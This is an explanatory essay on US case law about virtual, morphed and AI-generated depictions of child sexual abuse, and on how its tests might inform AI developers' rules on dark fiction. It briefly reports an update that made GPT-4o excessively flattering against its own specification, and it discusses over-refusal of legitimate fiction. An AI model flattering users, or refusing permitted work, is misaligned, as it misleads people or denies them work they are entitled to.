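# Virtual depictions in court and what they teach AI policies on harmful fiction

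## What is a virtual depiction, and what must a rule about it decide?

A virtual depiction is an image, video or text that shows an invented person or event instead of a recorded one. Novels, cartoons and computer-animated films are made almost entirely of such depictions, and almost none of them raise legal problems. The exception is depictions that sexualise children, which courts have dealt with for more than forty years. Recordings of real abuse are the easy case because US law gives them no protection. It is much harder to decide whether a government may also ban a picture or story that involves no real child.

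Companies that build generative AI face a version of the same problem. Their models write fiction and make pictures on request, so the companies have to decide in advance what the models will refuse, and the pressure to do so is growing. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse imagery online, in which AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse rose by 26,385% between 2024 and 2025.

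Older statutes and rulings call the illegal material "child pornography", and the statutes still use that term. The US Department of Justice and several federal appeals courts now prefer "child sexual abuse material", or CSAM, because they consider it more accurate. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted the newer term in an August 2026 ruling, which LAW.co published as *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

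### The range of material

Photographs and films of real abuse are at one end of the range. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, the section defining terms for federal offences of this kind, covers any visual depiction whose production involved a minor (anyone under eighteen) engaging in sexually explicit conduct.

A morphed image is a picture of a real child that someone has altered so that the child appears in sexual conduct. The child may never have been touched, but is real and can be recognised. Federal law covers these images if a face, a likeness or some other feature, such as a birthmark, makes the child recognisable as an actual person. Prosecutors do not have to prove who the child is.

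A wholly virtual image shows no real or identifiable child, but current software can make it look exactly like a photograph. The line between virtual and morphed images is less clear than the definitions suggest. Some techniques, such as face swapping, start with a picture of a real person, while full synthesis may involve nobody in particular. However, Mai and colleagues describe a study of six synthetic face-recognition systems that matched generated faces to real faces in the training data for every dataset. That study's researchers did not think a similarity score alone proved that a real face had leaked through, and human reviewers disagreed about some of the matches.

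Viewers don't mistake drawings, cartoons and paintings for photographs, and the federal definition exempts them from its clause on realistic computer images. They can still be criminal under a separate obscenity statute. In a 2025 decision, which Hall Approved lists as *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit held that a reasonable jury could find three anime images obscene.

Text falls outside the federal definition, which covers only visual depictions. That limit has a constitutional basis. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court put child pornography outside the First Amendment's protection of speech, but confined the offence to works that "visually depict" sexual conduct by children. Written descriptions remained protected unless they were obscene. Text is still part of the practical problem for AI developers. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation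 & abuse* reports that some users try to get ChatGPT to write stories that sexualise minors.

### Four kinds of rule

An appearance test is a rule triggered by what a depiction looks like, whatever its origin. Congress adopted one in 1996, when it extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" in sexual conduct. The Supreme Court struck down that wording in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which the First Amendment Encyclopedia summarises, and Congress replaced it the next year with "indistinguishable from". An image now meets that clause if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. Such a test is practical because a police officer or content moderator can apply it without finding out where a picture came from, but it can also cover a picture whose making hurt no one.

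A provenance test depends on how a depiction was made, above all on whether a real child was used or is identifiable. *Ferber* is the source of this approach in US law. The justices reasoned that a recording permanently documents a child's abuse, that each new viewing adds to the harm, and that sales give people a motive to produce more. Artistic merit is no defence, because it does not reduce the harm to the child. The test needs facts from outside the image, so two pictures that look identical can have different legal status. Generative AI complicates those facts. In a legal overview of computer-generated CSAM, Pfefferkorn treats a model's training data as a possible link to real children, whether or not the finished image shows anyone identifiable.

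An obscenity test is triggered by sexual content that offends community standards and lacks serious value. The US version comes from *Miller v. California*, a 1973 Supreme Court case, and has three parts, all of which a prosecutor must establish:

- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, roughly a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex;
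- the work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable law specifically defines;
- the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The answer can vary by place, and the Supreme Court accepts that people in Maine may tolerate less than people in Las Vegas. Mai and colleagues point out that these criteria require judging context and cannot be determined from an image alone. This makes the test difficult to automate.

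The fourth possibility is a subject-matter rule, which applies to a work because of what it depicts, regardless of whether the subject is real, how the work was made or whether it has merit. AI developers have found this kind of rule attractive. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules listed only sexual content involving minors as "prohibited content", and the ban held even when a user supplied the text and only wanted it transformed. Someone applying such a rule still has to decide when a scene is sexual and when a character is a minor, and fiction is often vague about both.

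Applied to a work that sexualises a child, the four rules give different results:

| Material | Appearance test | Provenance test | Obscenity test | Subject-matter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of real abuse | Applies | Applies | Applies if obscene | Applies |
| Morphed image | Applies if realistic | Applies | Applies if obscene | Applies |
| Wholly virtual photorealistic image | Applies | Does not apply, unless training data count | Applies if obscene | Applies |
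| Drawing | Depends on the wording; the current US clause exempts drawings | Applies only if a real child is identifiable | Applies if obscene | Applies |
| Text | Nothing to look at | No photographed victim | Applies if obscene | Applies |

The row for text matters most for a language model. Two of the three tests, appearance and provenance, fit a model's fiction badly. No reader would mistake a paragraph for a photograph of a child, and writing one does not require a child in front of a camera, which was the harm that justified the provenance test. Unlike ordinary invented fiction, a text that describes a real recording or names a real child does have a link to a victim.

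That leaves obscenity law, which does cover written text. But a jury in an obscenity case judges a finished work as a whole, while a model often writes one scene of a book without access to the other chapters, which may not exist yet.

### Statutes and model specifications

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave. The developer uses it in training and evaluation. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution.

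The two documents have somewhat different purposes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of how the company's models behave, and written mainly for human readers who may want to inspect or dispute it. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* primarily for the model and expect it to shape the model's behaviour directly through training. Both companies combine a few fixed prohibitions with a larger body of guidance that adapts to circumstances. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Neither users nor outside developers can override a rule at the top "root" level, but a default lower down gives way when someone asks for something else. Anthropic's equivalent of the root level is a set of "hard constraints". The company explains in *Claude's new constitution*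 that it did not intend the rest as a rigid legal document.

A criminal statute leaves people physically able to do what it forbids, and a court punishes them afterwards if a prosecutor can prove the case. The prosecutor must also prove the defendant's state of mind, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ferber* that nobody may be convicted of this offence without some element of guilty knowledge. This process is slow. In *Anderegg*, a prosecution over AI-generated images, Meta reported the suspect material in October 2023, and in August 2026 the Seventh Circuit was still deciding whether one of the four charges could go to trial.

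A specification takes effect before the work exists by influencing what the system will produce, and no one stands trial if the system gets it wrong. A court can seize laptops, hear witnesses and ask experts about literary merit, but a model, as OpenAI acknowledges, can rely only on the current interaction, which rarely reveals the user's situation, intentions or later use of the text. A rule that works well in a courtroom may therefore be unusable in a chat window, even if everyone agrees with its purpose.

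Specifications also change faster than statutes. Congress amended its definitions in 1996, 2003, 2008 and 2018. OpenAI released its first Model Spec in May 2024 and had revised it at least four times by 18 August 2026, the date of an update recorded in its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Writing a rule into a specification does not make a model follow it, so a good line on fiction depends on the model's reliability as well as the rule's wording. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models keep to their developers' published rules, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec prohibited at the time. OpenAI says it treats such failures as serious bugs. It attributes some of them to training that lags behind the spec's text and others to models that learn the right answers for the wrong reasons.

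### Overbreadth and the as-applied challenge

When a US statute bans some speech it should have left alone, a court can strike down the whole statute or refuse to apply it to that speech. If a town banned all posters that show violence, museums, cinemas and bookshops would break the law every week, and a court could strike it down. If the town banned only posters that threaten a named person, and the police wrongly used the law against one satirist, a court would let the satirist go and keep the law.

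The first remedy is overbreadth, the doctrine that a law is void if it bans a substantial amount of protected speech along with speech it may ban. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a sweeping law frightens people into silence, and the public loses what they would have said. For that reason, the Court allows even a defendant whose own speech is unprotected to challenge the law on behalf of others. The Court also calls the doctrine "strong medicine" and requires that the examples of wrongly banned speech be realistic and their number be substantially out of proportion to the law's legitimate uses.

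The second remedy is the as-applied challenge, a claim that a law is unconstitutional on the facts of one case even if it is valid in others. The court examines only what this defendant did and ignores hypothetical cases, as the Seventh Circuit explained in *Anderegg*. Courts normally proceed this way, and overbreadth is the exception. JURIST (2023) reports in *US Supreme Court rules that law criminalizing encouragement of illegal immigration is constitutional* that Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in *Hansen* but urged the Court to reconsider the overbreadth doctrine in a suitable case.

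The counterpart of overbreadth in a model specification is a rule that makes the model refuse a great deal of legitimate fiction. The as-applied challenge has only a weak counterpart. A novelist whose request the model wrongly refuses can complain, and the developer may eventually revise the rule for everyone, but the novelist gets no hearing on the facts. A specification therefore has to handle more cases correctly in advance than a statute does, because no judge will later make exceptions for the hard ones.

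### Five criteria for a line on fiction

A line is stable if applying it produces the same result under pressure and across many cases. It is defensible if the developer can give a good reason for it and its drawbacks are acceptable. Of the five criteria that make this more concrete, the first three mostly concern stability and the last two defensibility.

1. The model can apply the rule to what it sees. A rule that depends on how a picture was made, or on what a user will do with a story next week, fails here unless the answer appears in the conversation.

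2. Rewording a request does not change the result. If the same scene is refused under one description and written under another, the rule governs phrasing and little else. Askell and colleagues count resistance to manipulation among the main advantages of clear rules.

3. Like cases come out alike. OpenAI has a useful version of this standard: one reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the lines, allowing for some judgment calls at the margins.

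4. The rule matches its stated reason. *Ferber* shows what a mismatch looks like. New York wanted to protect children from abuse during production, and the U.S. Supreme Court found that the *Miller* question about prurient interest "bears no connection" to whether a child had come to harm. A developer that justifies a rule by pointing to real victims has the same kind of explaining to do when the rule also covers invented ones.

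5. The cost to legitimate fiction is bearable. Serious novels deal with abuse, and survivors write about their own lives. A refusal can look like the free option for a company, but Askell and colleagues reject that view and regard excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm.

These criteria conflict. A flat ban on a subject is the easiest rule to apply consistently, but it is also likely to prohibit the most legitimate work. Careful judgment about context allows more of that work, though it gives a persistent user more to argue with. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment. They think firm rules make more sense when errors would have severe consequences, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation. Sexual content about children plausibly meets all three conditions, but it is much less clear how much other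 dark or dangerous fiction does.

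## When does it matter that a real child was involved?

The provenance test comes from the prosecution of Paul Ferber, who owned a Manhattan bookshop that specialised in sexual material. Ferber sold an undercover police officer two films of young boys in sexual conduct, and New York charged him under two laws. One banned promoting obscene sexual performances by children, and the other banned promoting any sexual performance by a child under sixteen, obscene or not. The jury acquitted him on the obscenity counts but convicted him on the others, and he received a 45-day sentence. New York's highest court then overturned the conviction because the second law could also cover medical books and serious plays.

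The split verdict gave the U.S. Supreme Court an unusually clear question, which was whether a state could punish the sale of sexual material because it showed children, even though a jury had declined to find it obscene. In July 1982 all nine justices agreed that New York could, although four did not join the main opinion.

### The five reasons in *Ferber*

Justice Byron White, who wrote that opinion, started from the state's interest in protecting children, calling the prevention of their sexual exploitation "a government objective of surpassing importance." He accepted the legislators' judgment that taking part in pornography harms children physically, emotionally and mentally. By then 47 states and the federal government had laws aimed at the production of child pornography. The harm to children explains why a state may punish producers, but Ferber was a shopkeeper, so New York also had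 to connect his sale with the abuse.

White found one connection in the permanent record that a film makes of the abuse. The child grows up knowing that the film is in circulation, which White treated partly as an invasion of privacy. He also argued that going after sellers may be the only realistic way to stop production, because producers work in secret but sellers need customers to find them. This policing argument is about children whom the trade may harm in future, while the privacy argument concerns one particular child and holds even if nobody makes another film. Later disputes over morphed images depend almost entirely on the privacy argument.

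White also described selling as an "integral part" of production because sales provide a motive to produce. Production was illegal throughout the country, and he relied on a 1949 case about union picketing in which the Court had refused to protect speech that served to carry out a crime. He added that a ban on sales would restrict speech no more than perfectly effective production laws, which would leave nothing to sell. That argument is persuasive for recordings of abuse, but it doesn't carry over to fictional depictions, because novels and cartoons could still be made and sold even if the laws against abusing children were perfectly enforced.

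White weighed these interests against the value of the material, which he considered "exceedingly modest, if not de minimis". He reasoned that a director who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger, or simulate it in a way the law allowed. New York was not censoring any theme or story, and an artist would lose at most some realism. White's claim that the law left every theme open holds only if a fictional substitute remains lawful.

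In a separate opinion, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor stressed that the U.S. Supreme Court had not required New York to exempt material of literary, scientific or educational value. White expected material such as medical textbooks to be a tiny fraction of what the law covered, and he left courts to deal with it case by case.

Finally, White argued that the new category fitted the Court's earlier decisions. The justices had already accepted that some speech loses protection because of its content, including "fighting words" (insults likely to provoke violence) and libel of people who are not public officials. In such categories the harm so clearly outweighs the value of the speech that judges need not weigh the two in each case. A jury applying the *Ferber* rule does not have to consider the work as a whole or decide whether it is patently offensive. That makes the rule much more predictable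 than obscenity law, but it also means that much depends on what the category includes.

### Possession at home

*Ferber* was about selling child pornography. Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a state could also punish someone for merely possessing it. Police in Columbus, Ohio, had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescent boys in Clyde Osborne's home, and a court had sentenced him to six months in prison. Osborne relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, the 1969 case in which the Court had protected the possession of obscene films at home.

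The Court ruled against him on this point because the two states had different reasons for their laws. Georgia had wanted to stop obscenity from poisoning the minds of viewers, and the justices had replied that a state may not legislate to control private thoughts. Ohio wanted to protect the children in the pictures. White, again writing for the Court, said that the state "does not rely on a paternalistic interest in regulating Osborne's mind". He thought Ohio could reasonably expect that punishing buyers and collectors would reduce demand and therefore production. Ohio also argued that laws against making and selling were no longer enough, because much of the trade had gone underground since *Ferber*. Nineteen states had already banned possession.

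White gave two further reasons. A ban encourages people to destroy their copies, which limits the continuing injury to the child, and there was evidence that abusers show such pictures to other children to seduce them. The second reason doesn't depend on how the picture was made, since an invented image could serve the same purpose. When the government later relied on it to defend a ban on invented images, the Court found it insufficient. *Osborne* rests on the injury to the child in the photograph and the market that leads to more such injuries.

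The justices were also careful not to outlaw ordinary family photographs. Ohio's statute referred simply to nudity, but the state's supreme court had read it to cover only lewd exhibition or a graphic focus on a child's genitals. That reading saved the law from Osborne's overbreadth challenge, but the Court still reversed his conviction because the trial judge had never told the jury that it had to find lewdness. The test therefore requires a judgment about the picture's content as well as proof that a real child was involved.

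### A real face in an invented scene

In an ordinary recording of abuse, the same child suffers the abuse and the exposure, but a morphed image can expose a child who was not abused to make it. Courts then have to decide whether the *Ferber* rule depends on the abuse or the exposure. The Supreme Court did not decide this in *Free Speech Coalition*. It set morphed images aside, saying they were "closer to the images in *Ferber*" than wholly virtual ones were.

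John Hotaling made sexual images by combining the faces of six girls with the bodies of adult women. He took one girl's picture from a computer he was repairing for her family, and the others came from photographs taken by his daughters and their friends. He argued that the images merely recorded his fantasies and harmed no actual child. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit asked whether an image "implicates the interests of an actual minor". It decided that these did, because the girls were the only recognisable people in the pictures, risked damage to their reputations, and suffered from knowing that an adult they trusted had exploited them. The court upheld his 78-month sentence.

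It is less clear how far that ruling depends on Hotaling's preparations. He had labelled many of the images with the girls' first names and a web address and had formatted the files as web pages, although there was no evidence that he had published them. The Second Circuit was "especially concerned" about the names and formatting, and used them to distinguish *State v. Zidel*, a 2008 case in which New Hampshire's supreme court had protected possession of similar images. Yet it concluded, without limiting the point to images prepared in this way, that sexually explicit images that use the faces of actual minors are not protected.

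The Sixth Circuit's *Doe et al. v. Boland* (2012) is a better test of the principle because the man who made the images was trying to prove a point in court. Dean Boland, a lawyer and technology expert, testified for defendants in CSAM cases and wanted to show that they might not have known whether the children in their pictures were real. He took photographs of two girls, aged five and six, from a stock photo website, altered them, and displayed the before-and-after versions in two Ohio proceedings and a federal trial in Oklahoma. After an FBI investigation, he admitted possessing illegal images, under an agreement that diverted his case from prosecution, and published an apology in a bar journal. The girls' families then sued him.

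The Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl, the statutory minimum, without requiring proof of what either had lost. It compared the injury to defamation, which damages a person by spreading something false. Boland's own demonstration counted against him, because if viewers can't tell a morphed image from a recording, the morphed image can do much of the same damage to a child's reputation. Boland objected that the girls could be harmed only if they found out about the pictures. The judges disagreed, partly because any digital file might enter the underground trade and partly because the girls would fear this for years.

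The objection has some force. Boland had shown the images to lawyers, court staff and people in courtrooms, which is far more limited than the circulation White described in *Ferber*. But the court's other argument seems stronger. Boland could have made the same point with altered pictures of adults, with virtual children, or with a child's picture placed in an innocent scene. The judges thought that morphed images of real children were never necessary for an artistic purpose either, since an adult actor or an invented child would produce the same visual effect. Like White, they supported a ban on images of real children by pointing to lawful fictional alternatives.

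The Eighth Circuit took a different approach in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). Jeffrey Anderson had put his eleven-year-old half-sister's face on an adult in a sexual picture and sent it to her through Facebook. He pleaded guilty, reserving the right to appeal, and received ten years, according to the ABA Journal's *8th Circuit rejects argument to dismiss federal child pornography indictment*. In *United States v. Bach* (2005), the same court had allowed a prosecution over a picture of a boy's face on another child's body, whereas Anderson's picture showed no child's body.

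Between the two cases, the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Stevens* (2010), about videos of cruelty to animals. The government argued that the videos should be unprotected because they had so little value, much as White had discussed the value of CSAM. The justices refused to create categories of unprotected speech simply by weighing costs and benefits. They explained that *Ferber* was a special case because the market for the material was "intrinsically related" to the abuse of children. The Eighth Circuit concluded that a morphed image falls outside the First Amendment only if it depicts the crime of abusing some child, even if the face is another child's.

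That made Anderson's picture protected speech, but he still lost. The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional standard, which requires a compelling government interest and a restriction narrowly drawn to serve it. The restriction must be "actually necessary" to achieve its purpose, according to the ruling as quoted in *This Is What We Will Do* (Turley, 2014). The prosecution met that standard because, according to the case summary in Justia's *United States v. Anderson* (2014), there was no less restrictive way to protect the girl from the exploitation and psychological harm caused by distributing the image.

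The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Mecham* (2020) is the fullest attempt to choose between these approaches. A computer technician in Texas found thousands of images on Clifford Mecham's computer, and police later recovered more than 30,000 files in which he had combined his granddaughters' faces with adult bodies. Mecham said he wanted revenge on his family for cutting him off from the children. He had emailed some videos to the eldest granddaughter, but prosecutors charged him only with possession. Like Anderson, he argued that after *Stevens* the ban could apply only to pictures whose making had involved abuse.

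The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument. From *Ferber* to *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court had repeatedly mentioned the harm to a child's reputation and emotional well-being. The judges thought a lower court should not conclude from a single paragraph in *Stevens*, a case about animals, that this harm no longer counted, especially as *Stevens* did not discuss it. They also worried that requiring an image to depict sexual abuse would cast doubt on ordinary prosecutions. Federal law covers some sexualised pictures of children whom nobody has touched, and the same court had upheld the conviction of a man who filmed his stepdaughters with a hidden bathroom camera.

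The point about precedent is convincing, but the hidden-camera example proves somewhat less than the court took from it. The man in that example seriously wronged real children by secretly recording their bodies, while Mecham made no such recording. The example shows that sexual contact isn't required, but not that reputational harm is enough without any sexual recording of a child. The court had to base that second conclusion on the concern for children's reputations in earlier cases, as it did when it held that a morphed image is unprotected "because" it depicts an identifiable child.

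Mecham's case shows that the absence of abuse can still matter at sentencing. The trial judge had increased his sentence under a guideline for material that portrays sadism or violence, but the Fifth Circuit sent the case back for resentencing. Under its precedents, the guideline applied only if an image portrayed pain inflicted when the image was made. The granddaughters' later distress did not qualify, and adding a child's face to an image of an ordinary sexual act between adults did not make the act painful. The recommended range fell from 97–121 months to 63–78 months.

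All four men lost, but the disagreement between the circuits matters in less extreme cases. In the Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits, the First Amendment does not protect a morphed sexual image of a recognisable child. In the Eighth, if no child's body appears in the image, the government has to justify the restriction under strict scrutiny. Anderson had sent the picture to the victim, which made the harm easy to show. Someone who made such an image and never showed it to anyone would have a better argument. Even the Fifth Circuit left open whether such a person could claim the privacy that *Stanley* protects, because Mecham had not raised the point. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case, so the split remains.

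The majority view has a practical advantage for AI developers. A model cannot detect whether abuse took place when a picture was made, but it can sometimes detect that a user has uploaded a child's photograph or named a real child. A developer can therefore enforce a rule against sexualising identifiable children within a conversation, at least when the user reveals who the child is. The reason for the rule also applies beyond the US category. A false story about a named schoolchild could damage the child's reputation much as a morphed picture does, even though *Ferber* confined the category to visual depictions. A developer could reasonably forbid both for that reason without claiming that every invented character involves a real victim.

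### Does training count as involvement?

An image generator learns from a collection of pictures, usually paired with captions. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, until it can make new pictures that match a description. If some of the training pictures recorded the abuse of real children, the model might use patterns partly learned from them to produce a sexual image of a child who does not exist. That image could be seen as wholly virtual or as a product of the real children's abuse.

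This possibility became much more concrete in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of online platforms, reported on a dataset called LAION-5B. The German non-profit LAION had compiled it as a list of more than five billion web links to images, with captions. The Stanford researcher David Thiel identified 3,226 entries that he suspected led to CSAM, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. Developers had trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a version without 2,236 suspect links. The finding established that the material was in a widely used training source, but not how much any particular model had learned from it, since developers filter their data and some links stop working.

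The Seventh Circuit came close to the legal question in its August 2026 ruling in *Anderegg*, a case about images made with Stable Diffusion. In the opinion published by LAW.co, Judge John Lee's concurrence, which one of the other two judges joined, cited research that had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset. Lee suggested that a market for AI-generated images might affect demand for the real images on which models can train, which would revive the concern about markets in *Osborne*. However, the government had not made this argument and had conceded that the images could not be linked to an actual child. Lee considered the record insufficient to evaluate the issue, and the court did not decide it.

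The child-protection group PACT makes a broader argument. In *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, it objects that such imagery "is not created in a vacuum", because the technology depends on the images it learned from. Every image generator depends on its training images, even one whose developers have removed all abuse material, so this dependence is not enough. The objection holds only if the training images also included recordings of abuse.

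If that fact can be proved, several of White's reasons apply to some extent. Survivors may reasonably regard training as another use of a recording that should not exist, and Mai and colleagues describe models trained on abuse imagery as revictimising them. In *Ferber*, the Court took seriously the pain of knowing that a recording is still circulating. A survivor who learns that a company has used the recording to build a product has a similar complaint, even if no customer will ever see the original.

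The economic argument depends on who did the training. LAION gathered links from the web automatically and paid nobody for the linked pictures, so it is hard to see how its dataset gave anyone a motive to abuse a child. Mai and colleagues explain, however, that people can adapt a general model by training a small add-on file on a few images with consumer hardware. Someone who wants an add-on that specialises in abuse imagery does have a reason to look for real examples. If many people did this, it could create the kind of demand that worried the Court in *Osborne*.

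A prosecutor could try two routes under federal law. The first is to argue that training the model is a stage of production, so a minor was involved in producing the picture. This would stretch wording that most naturally describes a child in front of a camera. The second is the clause on morphed images, which covers a person whose childhood image was used to create the picture. This seems more promising, but the person must also be recognisable, and a child whose picture was one of billions of training images will usually leave no recognisable trace.

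The main objection to treating training as provenance is that nobody can trace an ordinary output to a particular child. Researchers have developed membership inference attacks, which test whether a model learned from a given picture. Mai and colleagues report that these methods do not consistently achieve the very low false positive rate a court would need. They work better on small add-ons that have learned a few pictures too closely, but even then an investigator has to know which picture or person to look for. A positive result would show only that the model had learned from the picture, not that the picture contributed to a specific output.

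Models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. If that image recorded abuse, the copy would be the clearest case for liability, because it would be another copy of the permanent record that White described. US Department of Justice guidance already treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image, so a prosecutor might even argue that the model itself is CSAM. The available evidence suggests that such copying is rare. One study cited by Mai and colleagues found 109 near copies among 350,000 of the most duplicated training examples. Most outputs are not copies, so the argument that training makes every output a product of abuse has to cover those too.

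Failing to name the child does not defeat the argument by itself, since federal law does not require this for morphed images either. Causation is a bigger problem. A model may be able to combine things it learned separately, such as the appearance of children and the sexual conduct of adults, without having been trained on a recording of abuse. Mai and colleagues make a related point about tools, which can each be harmless alone but produce abuse imagery in combination. If a model would have made much the same picture without the illegal training images, it is difficult to say that those images caused it.

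Treating all training as provenance would also have strange results. Two users could receive indistinguishable pictures from two models, and only one picture would be illegal, because one developer had cleaned its data badly. Neither user could know this. The theory also doesn't explain why the badly trained model's landscapes should remain lawful, since they come from the same weights. A court could limit the rule to sexual images of children, but then a picture's legality would depend heavily on its subject, when provenance was supposed to decide it.

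The case for liability is much stronger against someone who knowingly trains a model on recordings of abuse than against someone whose output has no demonstrable link to them. Lawmakers can also regulate the tool without tracing its outputs to particular recordings. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute an image generator made with the intention of producing CSAM. Mai and colleagues warn that intention may be hard to prove when police seize a generator without any prompts or pictures. The obvious step for a company that wants to avoid using real abuse is to check its data against lists of known material before training. That protects the children in the recordings, but it does not settle what the model should do when someone asks for a story or picture about a fictional child.

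## Why did the Supreme Court strike down a ban on images that only appear to show a child?

Before 1996, every federal law against child pornography applied only to images of real children. Congress had mostly followed the Supreme Court, dropping an obscenity requirement two years after *Ferber* and banning possession soon after *Osborne*. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 went further than either ruling. Legislators expected computers to produce images that nobody could distinguish from photographs, and they banned such images even if no child had been involved.

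The Act defined child pornography in four ways. One definition covered recordings of real children and another covered morphed images of identifiable children. Nobody challenged those two in the case that followed. Another covered any picture that "is, or appears to be, of a minor engaging in sexually explicit ...". The last covered any picture promoted or described "in such a manner that conveys the impression" that it showed a minor in such conduct. The conduct could be simulated. For a first offence, distribution carried up to 15 years in prison and possession up to five.

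The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for California's adult-entertainment industry, challenged the ban in court along with the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and an erotic photographer. According to *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a brief the Department of Justice filed in April 2001, the challengers said they used only adult models and did not market their work as child pornography. They had still held back some works for fear of prosecution.

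A federal trial judge upheld the Act, reasoning that Congress was concerned with the images' effects on children and was not regulating ideas. The Ninth Circuit reversed. In the majority opinion, Judge Molloy (1999) held that Congress could not ban computer images as child pornography if no real child was used to make or distribute them. Four other federal appeals courts upheld the same provisions, leaving the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement.

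On 16 April 2002, Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, held that both challenged clauses were overbroad. The "appears to be" clause covered wholly virtual images as well as sexual images of young-looking adults. The justices rejected the ban on wholly virtual images by six votes to three. Seven justices rejected the ban on images of young-looking adults, and seven rejected the "conveys the impression" clause.

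### What the Act would have covered

*Ferber* had allowed prosecutors to skip the obscenity test when making a picture had harmed a child, and the 1996 Act extended that exception to pictures made without harming anyone.

Corn-Revere (2002), in *Cyberspace Cases Force Court to Reexamine Basic Assumptions of Obscenity*, lists the works that Kennedy thought were at risk, including performances of *Romeo and Juliet*, the then-recent Hollywood films *Traffic* and *American Beauty*, and possibly "a picture in a psychology manual". The films cast adults as teenagers, and a viewer could easily take such an actor for someone under eighteen. If a scene was explicit enough to meet the definition, the film's quality and the scene's purpose would not have mattered.

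The Act's defences did not solve this problem. A distributor who had not marketed a film as showing minors could avoid conviction by proving that the performers were adults. That defence did not apply to possession, for which the only defence was to have had fewer than three items and to have promptly destroyed or reported them. In her separate opinion in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), O'Connor pointed out that anyone who owned three such films therefore had no defence.

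Government lawyers replied that Congress had meant to cover only images that were "virtually indistinguishable" from photographs of real children. On that reading, drawings, cartoons, paintings and sculptures would be lawful, and a director could imply a sexual act without showing it. But the lawyers denied that the First Amendment required an exception for works of serious value, because an abuser could misuse a good film as easily as a bad one. They accepted only that prosecutions over educational or artistic works would raise harder questions. This position fit their account of the harm, but it also confirmed Kennedy's concern that the Act applied regardless of a work's merit.

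The "conveys the impression" clause had a different defect. It could make a film illegal because of how someone had advertised it. If a dishonest seller advertised a lawful film of adults as child pornography, a later owner could be prosecuted under the Act for possessing it, even though someone else had made the false claim. Congress could have punished the seller for the advertisement instead.

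### The government's four arguments

These examples mattered only if the First Amendment protected the images. The government argued that it did not, describing four ways in which virtual images were "intrinsically related" to the sexual abuse of children, a phrase from *Ferber*. Kennedy's general answer was that any causal link was "contingent and indirect", since the Act banned speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

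The government's first argument for the ban was that abusers could use the images to groom children. Congress had found that abusers show children such pictures to persuade them that sex with adults is normal. The psychologist Victor Cline had testified that about a third of the molesters in his practice had used child pornography in this way, and Los Angeles police had found it in more than 20% of 320 cases. Almost all this evidence concerned pictures of real children, but a realistic virtual image would presumably have the same effect, because the child would not know the difference. The government compared the images to burglary tools, which states may ban because burglars often use them.

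Kennedy answered that cartoons, video games and candy can also help an abuser to lure a child, and nobody would expect a ban on those. The comparison is a little weak, since candy cannot teach a child that abuse is normal. His stronger point is that the state can punish an adult who gives obscene material to a child or solicits a child for sex without taking the material away from every other adult. The government had also cited the remark about grooming in *Osborne*, but Milstead (2004), in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, observes that nothing in *Osborne* suggested that this reason would have been enough by itself.

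The government's next argument was that virtual images encourage people who are already attracted to children. *Senate Report 104-358* contains a finding that traffic in child pornography "inflames the desires" of those who prey on children. Government lawyers knew that this argument was hard to make under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 case that lets a state punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The lawyers asked for more latitude because children can rarely resist, abuse happens in secret and the images have little value.

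The majority refused to uphold the ban on the ground that the images might encourage crime at some indefinite future time. Kennedy warned that free speech is "most in danger when the government seeks to control thought". The evidence that the images led to abuse was also weaker than the evidence on grooming. Cline had testified that the overwhelming majority of the paedophiles he had seen used such images before abusing children, but people who look at images and never abuse anyone are much less likely to end up in a clinic or a police file. One of the government's own sources acknowledged that some paedophiles only collect and fantasise. The testimony therefore could not establish how often the images led to abuse, or whether the abuse would have happened without them.

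The market argument was closer to the reasoning of *Ferber*. Witnesses had told Congress that collectors trade pictures with each other, so a person could exchange virtual images for recordings of real abuse. Kennedy replied that *Ferber* was about how a work was produced. He also argued that few producers would risk prison by abusing real children if buyers could legally obtain images that looked the same.

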